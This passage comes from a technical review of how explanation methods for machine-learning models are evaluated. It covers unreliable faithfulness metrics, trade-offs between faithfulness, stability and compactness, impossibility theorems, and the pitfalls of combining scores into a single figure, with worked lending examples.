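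The other choice is how to treat factors that interact, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting does not determine this choice. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the applicant's credit use were recorded incorrectly, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

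Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve that problem but create another. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Changing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of it to either factor, just as a and b get no attribution when an evaluator removes one feature at a time. The law requires the principal reasons but doesn't specify how to divide joint effects between factors. A lender therefore has to defend its own rule, and two lenders with different rules could both reasonably claim to be faithful.

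### The case that the metrics are unreliable

Alternatively, faithfulness may be a single quantity that the metrics measure badly. The classic evidence is in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), which borrowed its tests from psychology. A psychological test is valid if it measures what it should, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Checking a faithfulness metric's validity would require knowing the correct explanations, so the paper tested reliability instead, since an unreliable metric can't be valid.

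They trained a small network to sort pictures into ten classes and generated heatmaps for 10,000 test pictures with four explanation methods and an edge detector, which ignores the network. They scored the heatmaps by deleting pixels from most to least important, deleting them in reverse order, and correlating each pixel's importance with the effect of changing it alone. To delete a pixel, they replaced it with either the average colour or a random one.

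The metrics did poorly in several ways:

- Rankings varied from picture to picture. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking every time and 0 means chance, the best result was 0.48. Researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable.
- The choice of replacement colour changed the winner. When the most important pixels went first, gradient × input ranked top with average colours and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, ranked top with random ones.
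- Reversing the order of deletion reversed the ranking of methods, and the edge detector was among the best when the least important pixels went first.
- Scores from the correlation metric were only weakly related to those from deleting the most important pixels first, with correlations from 0.00 to 0.34.

The edge detector scores well because it gives low importance to large blocks of a single colour, and painting over those blocks with the average colour removes little information. A metric can therefore give a good score to an explanation that has no connection to the model.

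The variation between pictures is weaker evidence, because different methods may really be better for different pictures. Tomsett and colleagues also stress that they tested one model on one task, so their results show that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. They advise others to repeat the checks on their own models, and *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of them for that purpose.

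Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover later tried to test validity as well, in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024). They argue that checks like Tomsett's depend on disputed assumptions about how a good metric behaves. They instead used decision trees, whose decision steps are visible. They trained the trees on two sets of 52,000 artificial images and took the correct explanation to be the pixels the tree examined to reach its answer. Four common metrics should have given these explanations perfect scores, but the best was 30% off. The researchers concluded that the metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

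However, their test assumes that each output has a single perfect explanation. A tree for the max(a, b) model could first test whether a is 1 and, if so, go straight to c without testing b, so that its path contains only a and c. If b is also 1, removing a sends the tree down another branch, which tests b and gives the same score. A metric that removes one feature at a time will then correctly show that removing a has no effect. Part of the 30% could therefore reflect the difference between whether the tree tested a pixel and whether the output would change without it.

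A newer comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable to the metrics. It tested 13 explanation methods with 17 metrics on models that read documents. Several faithfulness metrics agreed with each other moderately or strongly, but monotonicity and a version of infidelity with added noise gave unreliable results. Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall, which may be partly because it removes parts of the input, as many of the metrics do.

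### Inputs the model was never trained on

Most of these metrics delete part of the input, and the result may be unlike any input in the training data. Suppose that in the training data for the max(a, b) model, a and b are always both 1 or both 0. A second model that uses min(a, b) instead would give the same score for every realistic input. But removing {a, c} lowers the first model's score by 0.3 and the second's by 0.9. The two models differ in comprehensiveness only because they respond differently to a combination of a and b that never occurs in the training data.

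Someone can exploit this to raise scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added a detector for texts from which an evaluator has removed words, so that the system can respond to them differently. On a set of medical articles, the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen importance scores rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's accuracy stayed the same. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately wrong heatmap called Fake-CAM that outscored leading methods on existing metrics.

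Researchers have looked for more natural ways to delete parts of an input. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses an image generator to fill the gap. Saifullah and colleagues compare possible replacements for text, layout and images by randomly replacing between 10% and 80% of the input and measuring how well the model performs. But a fall in performance is hard to interpret, because the replacements may be unlike the model's training data or may have removed information necessary for the task.

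Unnatural inputs are probably not the only problem. One of the two image sets in the decision-tree study had black backgrounds, so that blacked-out areas would look normal, but the metrics still did not give perfect scores.

### What goes on the faithfulness axis

If several metrics are noisy measurements of one quantity, averaging them should give a value closer to the true one, and the profile can keep a single faithfulness axis with a margin of error. If they measure different things, the average may not measure any of them. In the max(a, b) example, subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives 0.3 for both rationales, even though {a, b} is better for someone who wants to know what the score depends on and {a, c} is better for someone who wants to know what is enough to produce it.

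Unreliability can't explain that example, because the model is fully known and the calculations involve no sampling or randomness. An incomplete definition can't explain every disagreement either. Once an evaluator has fixed the comparisons, the assessment and the aggregation, two estimates of the resulting score should agree, and if they don't, at least one is wrong.

Some disagreements could be of either kind. Suppose an evaluator replaces a pixel with an average colour and then with a random one. Both are imperfect ways to test what happens when the model loses the pixel's information, so if that is her question, the difference between the results is error. But if she wants to know what happens when the pixel turns grey, only the average colour answers her question. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement can cause either kind of disagreement.

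A profile therefore needs a more specific label than "faithfulness". The lender could report one score for whether its decision depends on the reasons in a letter and another for whether those reasons are enough to produce it. It could state the reference applicant for each score, and each would still need a reliability check. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that no single test captures every aspect of faithfulness, and want researchers to choose tests that match what an explanation is for. Sarpong and Commey advise evaluators to use several metrics and report where the results disagree, which is sensible as long as evaluators also state what each metric tests.

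### Whether stability and comprehensibility have the same problem

Stability also has to be defined more precisely before anyone can measure it. Besides max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation near an input, Yeh and colleagues describe a measure that divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. The two measures can rank methods differently. The refused applicant's attributions have a max-sensitivity of 0.3 for a distance limit of 0.1, and a ratio of 3. Suppose another method's explanation jumps by 0.2 when the input moves by 0.01, and then stays the same. That method has a better max-sensitivity, 0.2, but a much worse ratio, 20.

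The problem is milder for stability than for faithfulness, because an uninformative explanation that never changes scores best on all the stability measures that Yeh and colleagues discuss. For infidelity, a measure of faithfulness, the best-scoring explanation depends on which comparisons are chosen.

A popular way to measure comprehensibility is to count the parts of an explanation, with 51 references in the catalogue by Dembinsky and colleagues, but the count depends on what qualifies as a part. An explanation of a scanned form can assign importance to fragments of words or whole words, and to pixels or patches of the image. Saifullah and colleagues point out that methods that use larger units get better complexity scores for that reason alone, so they convert every explanation to words and patches before comparing them. Several of their complexity metrics then agreed fairly well. This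 agreement shows that the metrics measure much the same property, but that property is the size or concentration of an explanation rather than how easy it is to understand.

Asking people to rate explanations can produce the opposite problem, where several names refer to one measurable quantity. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), users rated explanations of a system that detects fake reviews on six scales, including cognitive load, satisfaction and decision support. Users answered the questions within each scale consistently, so each scale looked reliable. But for many pairs of scales, answers were almost as closely related across the two scales as within each one. Users may have been reporting the same general liking or dislike on all six scales. If so, a profile with a separate axis for each scale would make one finding look like six.

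## Whether improving one property costs another

Scoring each property separately matters most when the properties conflict. If one explanation were best on all of them, a lender could use that one. Subhash and colleagues conclude from earlier research that no single explanation will have every property, but they describe ways to avoid several of the conflicts.

Some conflicts between properties follow from their definitions, so no method can avoid them. Others arise only for certain models or methods. Still others are only apparent, because a better method could improve both properties at once.

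### A conflict small enough to solve

Suppose a model takes one feature, x, and outputs its absolute value, |x|, so its graph is a V with the point at zero. An explanation of the model reports the slope, which is how fast the output rises as x rises. The slope is −1 at x = −0.1 and 1 at x = 0.1. Both explanations are correct, but they are opposites even though the two inputs are almost the same.

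To make the explanations more stable, someone could look for two slopes, a at −0.1 and b at 0.1, that minimise:

(a + 1)² + (b − 1)² + λ(b − a)²

The first two terms are the squared errors in the slopes, and the last penalizes the jump between them. A larger λ gives more weight to stability. The problem is symmetrical, so the best a is −b, and the sum becomes 2(b − 1)² + 4λb². This is smallest when b = 1/(1 + 2λ), so a = −1/(1 + 2λ).

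With λ at 0, the slopes are exact. With λ at 0.5, they are −0.5 and 0.5, which reduces the jump between them from 2 to 1 but leaves a squared error of 0.25 at each point. As λ grows, both slopes approach zero, where the explanation would be perfectly stable but useless.

Any method that makes the jump smaller must change at least one of the exact slopes. But whether this conflict arises depends on the model. In the lender's formula, an extra £10,000 of income adds two points for every applicant, so the exact slopes are already perfectly stable.

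The answer also depends on how faithfulness is defined. An exact slope describes the effect of tiny changes in x, but an evaluator may want the explanation to predict what happens when x rises or falls by 1. Infidelity measures the error in those predictions as the average squared gap between the predicted and actual changes in the output. The table shows the results of using the average slope within some distance of each point as the explanation there.

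| Distance averaged over | Slopes at −0.1 and 0.1 | Jump | Squared error in each slope | Infidelity for changes of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.62 |
| 0.2 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 1 | −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 10 | −0.01 and 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

For tiny changes, every gain in stability makes the explanation less faithful. For changes of 1, averaging over a distance of up to 1 improves both stability and faithfulness, and only averaging over a longer distance makes the explanation less faithful.

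### When smoothing helps

Yeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They used SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of many slightly altered copies of an input. On pictures of handwritten digits, smoothing the plain gradient cut its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. As they let the copies differ more from the input, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

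In tests of three explanation methods on three sets of pictures, smoothing never worsened infidelity or sensitivity, but it sometimes left a score unchanged. The plain gradient's sensitivity stayed at 1.15 on one set, and Guided Backprop's infidelity stayed at 0.15 on another. Each score is an average over only 50 pictures.

Yeh and colleagues also proved that smoothing lowers infidelity under certain conditions. Roughly, the explanation has to vary much more than the model does between nearby inputs, and its errors have to point in different directions so that they cancel out. Smoothing then removes noise that the explanation method added, but it may remove accurate information about the model if the model itself behaves very differently at nearby inputs. Subhash and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which averaging explanations greatly reduced faithfulness. This fits the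 other findings, since too much smoothing also raised infidelity on the digits.

Once an explanation is good enough, improving it further can require choosing between properties. Yeh and colleagues built one explanation to minimise infidelity when an evaluator removes square patches from a picture. On the digits, it had the best scores for both infidelity and sensitivity. On ImageNet, it had the lowest infidelity, 0.04, but the worst sensitivity, 1.33. A smoothed version of Guided Backprop had a lower sensitivity, 0.41, but a higher infidelity, 0.15, so neither explanation was better on both.

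Changing the model can also improve both scores. Yeh and colleagues tested a network trained on pictures altered to mislead it. The plain gradient had a sensitivity of 0.21 and an infidelity of 0.36 on this network, compared with 2.32 and 2.42 on an ordinary one. A lender could consider such training for its next model, but this would not improve explanations of decisions its current model has already made.

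### Combining several explanations

Bhatt and colleagues tried to improve explanations by combining them. They proved that a weighted average of two explanation methods has an average sensitivity no higher than the weighted average of the two methods' sensitivities. This guarantee is modest, because the combination could still be more sensitive than the better of the two.

They also developed a method, AVA, that explains an input by averaging the Shapley values of its nearest neighbours in the data, with closer neighbours counting more. Average sensitivity fell on all three datasets they tested, for example from 0.47 to 0.31 on hospital records. Complexity fell slightly on the other two datasets but rose from 2.33 to 2.61 on the hospital records, so the explanations there became more stable but less concentrated.

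They reported no faithfulness scores for these combined explanations, which is a serious gap. Suppose the refused applicant's nearest neighbours all owe nothing. With zero debt as the reference, each neighbour's debt attribution is zero, so the applicant's combined attribution for debt would also be zero, even though her £10,000 debt lowered her score by three points.

Averaging explanations can produce a more complex one. If one explanation gives all the importance to income and another gives it all to debt, each has the lowest possible complexity, but their average divides the importance between two features. Bhatt and colleagues therefore designed two procedures that search for a simpler combination. On one picture of a digit, the better procedure reduced complexity to 3.21, compared with 3.69 for the simplest single explanation. They note that the simplest possible explanation would give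 all the importance to one pixel, which is unlikely to be a useful goal.

### Choosing the balance directly

Bhatt and colleagues improved one property at a time and suggested that future work could improve several together. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) does this by extending the kind of calculation in the |x| example to many inputs and features. The method finds the explanations that minimise a weighted sum of penalties for unfaithfulness, instability, complexity and lack of smoothness. An explanation lacks smoothness here when similar features, such as neighbouring pixels, get very different attributions. The user sets the weights, but deciding what they should be is a separate problem.

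If the user knows every input in advance, the method can calculate all the explanations together. If requests arrive one at a time, the method fits a smooth function to the exact slopes at a sample of inputs, treating those slopes as noisy observations. This second version handles fewer properties.

Adjusting an existing method is less reliable. When Tadesse and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on a function made of cubed terms, more smoothing made the explanations less faithful without the gain in stability a user might expect. With a single feature x, for example, the slope of x³ is 3x², so the exact slopes at 1 and 2 are 3 and 12. Averaging over random changes to x with a standard deviation of 1 adds 3 to every slope, giving 6 and 15. Both slopes are now wrong, and they still differ by 9.

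For the exponential function, more smoothing made both properties worse. The same amount of averaging multiplies every slope by about 1.65, which increases both the errors and the gaps. Yeh and colleagues tested larger changes to the input, whereas faithfulness here means matching the exact slopes, so these results don't contradict theirs.

Tadesse and colleagues describe their four properties as incompatible unless the model is linear, like the lender's formula. Linearity removes the conflict between faithfulness and stability, but faithfulness can still conflict with low complexity. Their complexity penalty is the sum of the attributions' absolute values. The lender's exact slopes of 2, 1 and −3 give a penalty of 6, and any explanation with a lower penalty must get at least one slope wrong.

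Their method generally found better trade-offs than the alternatives, but mostly on simple formulas with three features. They also applied it to small networks and one large image classifier. Being able to choose a balance could still be useful. Tadesse and colleagues cite research in which faithful explanations helped people audit a model, while stable ones helped them reason about what it would do in other cases.

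### Requirements that no method can satisfy together

A lender can't have attributions that always add up to an applicant's score and also never differ between similar applicants. If an extra £1,000 of income raises the score by 0.2, at least one attribution must change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) reports a related proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that attributions which add up in this way cannot be only "weakly dependent" on the input. The lender's example rules out only perfect stability, and a change of 0.2 would hardly matter to an applicant.

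A more serious conflict affects explanations meant to help people change a decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that for some models, no attribution method can both point people towards a useful change and avoid sudden jumps as the input changes. Suppose a model's score is |x|, it approves scores of 1 or more, and people can change their x by up to 1.2. Someone at −0.5 can reach approval only by lowering x, so the attribution should be negative, while someone at 0.5 can reach it only by raising x, so the attribution should be positive. If attributions change without a jump, they must be zero somewhere in between, and a person at that point gets no direction even though approval is within reach.

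The theorem shows only that some models are like this. In the lender's formula, more income always helps, so an attribution method can indicate the same direction of change for every applicant.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable (unchanged by retraining) and complete (putting every pair of features in order). They checked the proof by computer. Suppose two training runs produce equally good models, one relying more on income and the other more on the ratio of debt to income. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, while a stable ranking must give both models the same order. Only reporting a tie avoids this conflict, and that makes the ranking incomplete.

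This situation seems to be common. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 models, which makes reversals rare and shows ties between features that the models use interchangeably. Averaging would suit a researcher who wants to know which features matter across many possible models, but it would be less useful to a refused applicant, because the lender used only one of those models to refuse her. If the lender only needs to explain that model, it can give up stability under retraining and keep a faithful, complete ranking.

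### An impossibility theorem for counterfactuals

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, examined nine possible requirements for methods that produce counterfactual explanations. They found seven combinations that no method can satisfy for every model and input. One of them consists of three requirements that sound reasonable:

- Every decision has at least one explanation.
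- An explanation mentions only facts that are currently true of the person.
- If those facts had been different in any way, and everything else had stayed the same, the decision would certainly have been different.

The case of the lender's refused applicant proves that the three requirements are incompatible. "If your income had not been £30,000, we would have approved you" fails the third requirement, because she would still have been refused if her income had been lower. Explanations that cite her time in the job or her debt fail for the same reason, since the time could have been shorter and the debt higher. Combining the facts doesn't help, because all of them could have been worse at once. No explanation satisfies both the second and third requirements, so the lender has nothing to send her, which violates the first.

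The theorem assumes a finite number of features, each with a finite number of possible values. One counterexample is enough to prove it, so it doesn't show how often a method would fail in practice. This conflict disappears if every feature has only two values. For example, if the only alternative to renting a home is owning one, "if you had not been renting" can only mean "if you had owned your home".

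An ordinary counterfactual, such as "If your income had been £45,000", avoids the conflict by dropping the second requirement, since it mentions a new value. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods produce explanations of this kind. These methods can always find one if they don't restrict which features may change. But the explanations are less compact, because each new value that would change the decision is a separate explanation. An explanation that mentions only current facts covers every alternative at once, but it may not exist.

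Amgoud and Cooper also proved that a method can satisfy any combination of the nine requirements that their results do not rule out. But a method can satisfy most of the requirements and still be useless. For example, a method that never returned an explanation would satisfy all of them except the requirement to return one.

### Completeness against compactness

The conflict between completeness and compactness depends heavily on the model. The lender's formula is complete and fits on one line. Subhash and colleagues make the same point about any model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. A readable explanation of a large network, however, has to leave something out.

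How much a short explanation leaves out depends on how the model spreads importance over its features. Suppose two models each score an applicant by adding up ten features. In one, every feature contributes 10% of the score, so an explanation that names two features accounts for 20% of it. In the other, two features contribute 95% of the score, so an explanation that names those two leaves out only 5%.

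Evaluators can make the choice explicit by setting a limit on the loss they will accept. Subhash and colleagues describe a measure called effective complexity, the smallest number of important features that keeps the expected error in the model's output below a chosen limit. If the limit allowed an explanation to miss 5% of the score, the second model would need two features and the first would need all ten. Subhash and colleagues also cite a proposal to judge methods on their whole range of trade-offs, from the most faithful explanation to the simplest.

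Some explanations are long only because they contain repetition. Merging ProtoPNet's duplicate prototypes, for example, would shorten its explanations without losing information. Explaining one decision at a time can also help, although the explanation may be wrong about other applicants. Another approach is to keep the longer explanation and design the display so that people spend more time on it. Subhash and colleagues cite work that did this, but it required more mental effort from users.

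### Overall faithfulness against equal faithfulness

Overall faithfulness and equal faithfulness across groups are compatible in principle. A surrogate that matched the model's output for every applicant would have perfect overall faithfulness and no gap between groups. The two can conflict when the surrogate is too simple to match the model everywhere, because the rule with the best overall score may be one that works best for the largest group.

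Suppose 80 of the lender's applicants are under 60 and 20 are 60 or over. The table shows how often three invented surrogates agree with the model.

| Surrogate | Under 60 | 60 or over | All applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 95% | 70% | 90% | 25 points |
| Rule B | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0 points |
| A separate rule for each group | 95% | 90% | 94% | 5 points |

If the lender had to choose between rules A and B, closing the gap would lower overall fidelity by five points. Explanations would become more accurate for older applicants but less accurate for younger ones. Using separate rules gives higher overall fidelity and a smaller gap than rule A, so the conflict between those two goals came partly from insisting on one rule. However, separate rules make the explanation of the model longer and require the lender to know each applicant's age group.

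Rule B has the smallest gap between the groups, but the separate rules are more accurate for both. A lender that insisted on exact equality would therefore choose worse explanations for both groups.

Tadesse and colleagues cite research by Balagopalan and colleagues as evidence of a trade-off between faithfulness and equality. The size of the trade-off for a particular lender depends on its model, its applicants and the explanations it is willing to consider. The lender should report each group's score as well as the gap between them, because the gap can shrink either when explanations improve for one group or when they get worse for the other.

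## Whether the scores can be combined into one

A lender that has scored several explanation methods on each property still has to pick one to produce its letters. The easiest way is to combine each method's scores into a single number and choose the method with the highest, but the many ways of combining scores can favour different methods.

Suppose three invented methods have these scores, where 1 is the best possible:

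| Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

No method beats another on every property. Five common rules give these results:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | A |
| Harmonic mean | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.55 | B |
| Weighted mean, with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.73 | C |
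| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 | A |
| At least 0.5 on every property | Fail | Pass | Fail | B |

The rules differ in how far a good score on one property can make up for a bad score on another. With the plain mean, A's high faithfulness fully offsets its poor stability. The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, which for A is 3 ÷ (1/0.95 + 1/0.30 + 1/0.70). Low scores have large reciprocals, so A's 0.30 for stability lowers its result sharply. A minimum for every property allows no offsetting. The weighted mean allows it at a rate that someone has to choose, and here stability counts three times as much as each of the other properties.

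### Putting the scores on one scale

Real metrics rarely all run from 0 to 1. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, compared explanations of networks that identify the decade of a map of global temperatures. One of their metrics runs from 0 to 1 and another from −1 to 1, and for both of these 1 is best. A third, which divides the change in an explanation by the change in the input, runs from 0 to infinity, and 0 is best. They borrowed a solution from weather forecasting, the skill score:

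skill = (method's score − random explanation's score) ÷ (perfect score − random explanation's score)

The skill score is 0 for a method that does as well as a random explanation, 1 for a perfect method, and negative for one that does worse than random. For example, the refused applicant's attributions have a ratio of 3 on the third metric, where a perfect ratio is 0. If random attributions had a ratio of 30, the skill score would be (3 − 30) ÷ (0 − 30) = 0.9.

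The choice of baseline can change which explanation ranks first. Suppose a random explanation would score 0.20 for stability and 0 for the other two properties. Rescaling changes the stability scores of A, B and C to about 0.13, 0.50 and 0.88, and their overall plain means to 0.59, 0.57 and 0.61. C now ranks above A, although the explanations and weights are the same. Rescaling widened every gap in stability by a quarter, which affects the order in the same way as giving stability more weight.

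Bommer and colleagues did not add up their skill scores. They advise researchers to decide which properties a task needs, calculate the skill scores for those properties, and compare or rank the methods. For their own task, they chose a method strong on faithfulness, but recommended also using one that responded better to randomization of the network, since the second method might reveal something different.

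### A harmonic mean and two fake heatmaps

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, did want a single number. They were comparing class activation maps, a family of heatmap methods that includes GradCAM, and they combined three scores:

- average drop, or how far the model's confidence falls when it sees only the highlighted parts of a picture
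- coherency, or how closely the heatmap matches a new one made from those highlighted parts
- complexity, or how much of the picture the heatmap highlights

Lower is better for average drop and complexity, so the formula subtracts each of them from 1:

ADCC = 3 ÷ (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop))

ADCC is the harmonic mean of average drop, coherency and complexity, with average drop and complexity reversed so that higher is better. One test of it used Fake-CAM, a useless heatmap that highlights the whole picture except for one corner pixel. On 50,000 pictures and a network called VGG-16, Fake-CAM had perfect coherency and an average drop of 0.15%, compared with 26.13% for the best real method, but its complexity was 100%, the worst possible. A plain mean of the three components would give Fake-CAM 67 out of 100, higher than GradCAM's 62. The harmonic mean is close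 to zero whenever one component is, so Fake-CAM's ADCC was 0.01, while the real methods scored between 46 and 82.

The harmonic mean gives no protection against a fake that is mediocre on one component and excellent on the others. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) built such a fake, called HalfCAM, which gives every pixel an importance of 0.5 except one at 0 and one at 1. On 1,000 pictures and four networks, its ADCC was comparable to those of real methods. It can score well because its complexity is about 0.5 and a network may recognise a picture at half brightness almost as easily as the original. If the confidence did not drop and the coherency were perfect, the ADCC would be 3 ÷ (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75.

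Someone trying to maximise ADCC could go further by setting the importance to 0.25 everywhere. The complexity would then be 0.25 and the ADCC would be 0.90, as long as the network still recognised the darker picture. This heatmap would contain no information about the model, yet it would score higher than every real method that Poppi and colleagues tested. A composite score is as open to manipulation as comprehensiveness, and a developer who improves a method by repeatedly checking its ADCC could drift towards faint, even heatmaps without intending to cheat.

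*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) makes the general point that ADCC has the same limitations as the metrics it combines. Researchers have continued to use ADCC. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) uses it as one of three main measures, but warns that such metrics may not fully capture how well CAM heatmaps explain a model.

Domeniconi and colleagues proposed ARCC, which replaces the weak component, average drop, with ROAD. ROAD compares the model's confidence without the most important pixels to its confidence without the least important ones. HalfCAM ranks almost all pixels equally, so the difference is small and its ARCC is low.

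They then tested the metrics on pictures where they had good reason to think they knew the right answer. They placed geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and used the same backgrounds for every class, so only the shape could reveal the class. Of the metrics they compared, ARCC correlated best with how closely a heatmap matched the shape. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures, ARCC did about as well as ROAD alone, so combining three scores brought no clear benefit there. In that second test, they compared the metrics with another composite, the plain average of scores for completeness, correctness and contrastivity.

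### Averaging ranks

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, 2024) object to averaging scores even after rescaling, because some metrics have no upper limit and a few extreme values can dominate the mean. They tested 17 attribution and attention methods with 20 metrics, on images and two kinds of three-dimensional data. For each metric, they took each method's median score for every combination of model and dataset, then ranked the methods by the average of these medians. They reported each method's average rank for faithfulness, robustness (stability) and complexity, and the standard deviation of its ranks.

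The standard deviation matters because an average rank can hide strong disagreement between metrics. On images, one method based on attention weights ranked first on three of the 11 faithfulness metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. Its average rank of about 7.5 suggests middling performance, but it ranked near that level on hardly any of the metrics.

Klein and colleagues did not combine the three criteria, but their results for images show how much a combined score would depend on the method used to combine them. The table shows their published ranks for three attribution methods, averaged in three ways, where a lower average is better.

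| What counts equally | Expected Gradients | DeepLIFT SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness and robustness, ignoring complexity | 4.9 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| All three criteria | 9.0 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| All 20 metrics | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

Each method leads in one row. Counting all 20 metrics equally gives faithfulness 55% of the weight, robustness 30% and complexity 15%, because 11 of the metrics measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. These shares reflect how many metrics researchers happen to have invented for each criterion.

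Expected Gradients does badly in the second row because all three complexity metrics ranked it last. Klein and colleagues doubt those metrics because they treat every pixel separately. A heatmap with one compact highlighted region can therefore count as more complex than one with scattered single pixels, even though most people would probably find the compact region easier to read. Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first method to try, which makes sense only for someone who gives the complexity ranking little weight.

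### A single degree of explainability

Francesco Sovrano and Fabio Vitali tried to measure explainability directly instead of combining scores for separate properties. *How to Quantify the Degree of Explainability* (2022) starts from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory that to explain something is to answer a question about it. Their metric, Degree of Explainability (DoX), uses language models to turn information into a network of linked facts and to search it. In *An objective metric for Explainable AI* (2023), they found that DoX rose along with the measured usability of explanations. They offer it as a cheaper and more objective alternative to user studies, and as a possible way to assess legal compliance.

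DoX is a single number, but it does not cover all the properties. It measures the explainability of correct information, so someone has to establish correctness first. Suppose the lender sent one letter stating that the applicant's debt took three points off her score and another stating that it added three points. Both letters answer the same questions, so a metric of this kind could score them equally, even though the second is false. DoX could supplement a test of faithfulness but not replace it. A single score also seems poorly suited to showing legal compliance in general, since Fresz and colleagues found that different laws require different properties.

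### The objection from social choice theory

Social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision, gives a reason to think there may be no right formula for combining the scores.

Suppose three more methods rank as follows on the three properties:

| Property | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | D | E | F |
| Stability | E | F | D |
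| Compactness | F | D | E |

A natural rule is to prefer whichever of two methods wins on most properties, but this doesn't always identify a best method. D beats E on faithfulness and compactness, E beats F on faithfulness and stability, and F beats D on stability and compactness, so each method loses to another. The rule does rank A, B and C, because A beats both of the others on two properties and B beats C on two.

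Other rules always produce a ranking, but they have different faults. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining the rankings of three or more options can meet four conditions that all sound reasonable. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied this theorem to Kuhn's criteria for choosing between scientific theories by treating each criterion as a voter. The same step works for the properties of explanations, where the conditions become:

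- The rule produces an overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate properties are.
- If one method beats another on every property, it also beats it overall.
- The overall order of two methods depends only on how each property ranks those two.
- No property is a dictator, meaning that whichever method does better on it always does better overall.

Average rank breaks the third condition. Suppose the lender adds two methods to its comparison of A, B and C. Both rank below the original three on faithfulness and compactness, and their stability scores of 0.40 and 0.50 are higher than A's but lower than B's. Nobody would choose either, because B is better on all three properties. But adding them moves A from third to fifth on stability, which worsens its average rank from 1.67 to 2.33. B's average stays at 2, so B now wins. The same could happen in any benchmark that averages ranks,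 depending on which methods its designers include.

A rule that puts faithfulness first and uses the other properties only to break ties meets the first three conditions but makes faithfulness a dictator. Someone who considers faithfulness essential might accept that. Okasha discusses a similar rule for theories, which puts fit with the data first. He objects that data contain noise, so the theory with the closest fit isn't always the best. The objection applies at least as strongly here, because faithfulness metrics are noisy too. Under this rule, an advantage of 0.01 on a faithfulness metric would outweigh any difference in stability or compactness, even if repeating the test might reverse that advantage.

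### Whether the scores are comparable

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, which leave out how far apart the methods are. The economist Amartya Sen showed that rules using more information can avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Knowing the size of the gaps within each property is not enough unless the scores are also comparable across properties, so that a gain in stability can meaningfully be called larger than a loss in faithfulness. Okasha argues that some criteria for scientific theories allow such comparisons and others do not, so scientists have to decide case by case.

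He also describes a less demanding option, which requires only that no score is negative and that each scale has a true zero. A lender could then compare percentage changes and rank methods by multiplying their scores. The products for A, B and C are 0.200, 0.216 and 0.198, so B ranks first. Doubling every stability score would double all three products and leave their order unchanged, whereas the method with the highest plain mean would change from A to C. But many explanation metrics have no true zero. A correlation can be negative, and the zero on a stability scale may just be a baseline someone chose.

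Skill scores put every metric on the same scale, with a random explanation at 0 and a perfect one at 1. This makes the numbers formally comparable, but it doesn't show that equal gaps are equally valuable. For one network that Bommer and colleagues tested, the methods' skill scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.93 for robustness and from 0.58 to 0.99 on one test of randomization. A gap of 0.08 therefore separates the best method from the worst on robustness but is small on randomization. A climate scientist has to decide whether these two gaps matter equally to her, because the metrics can't determine that.

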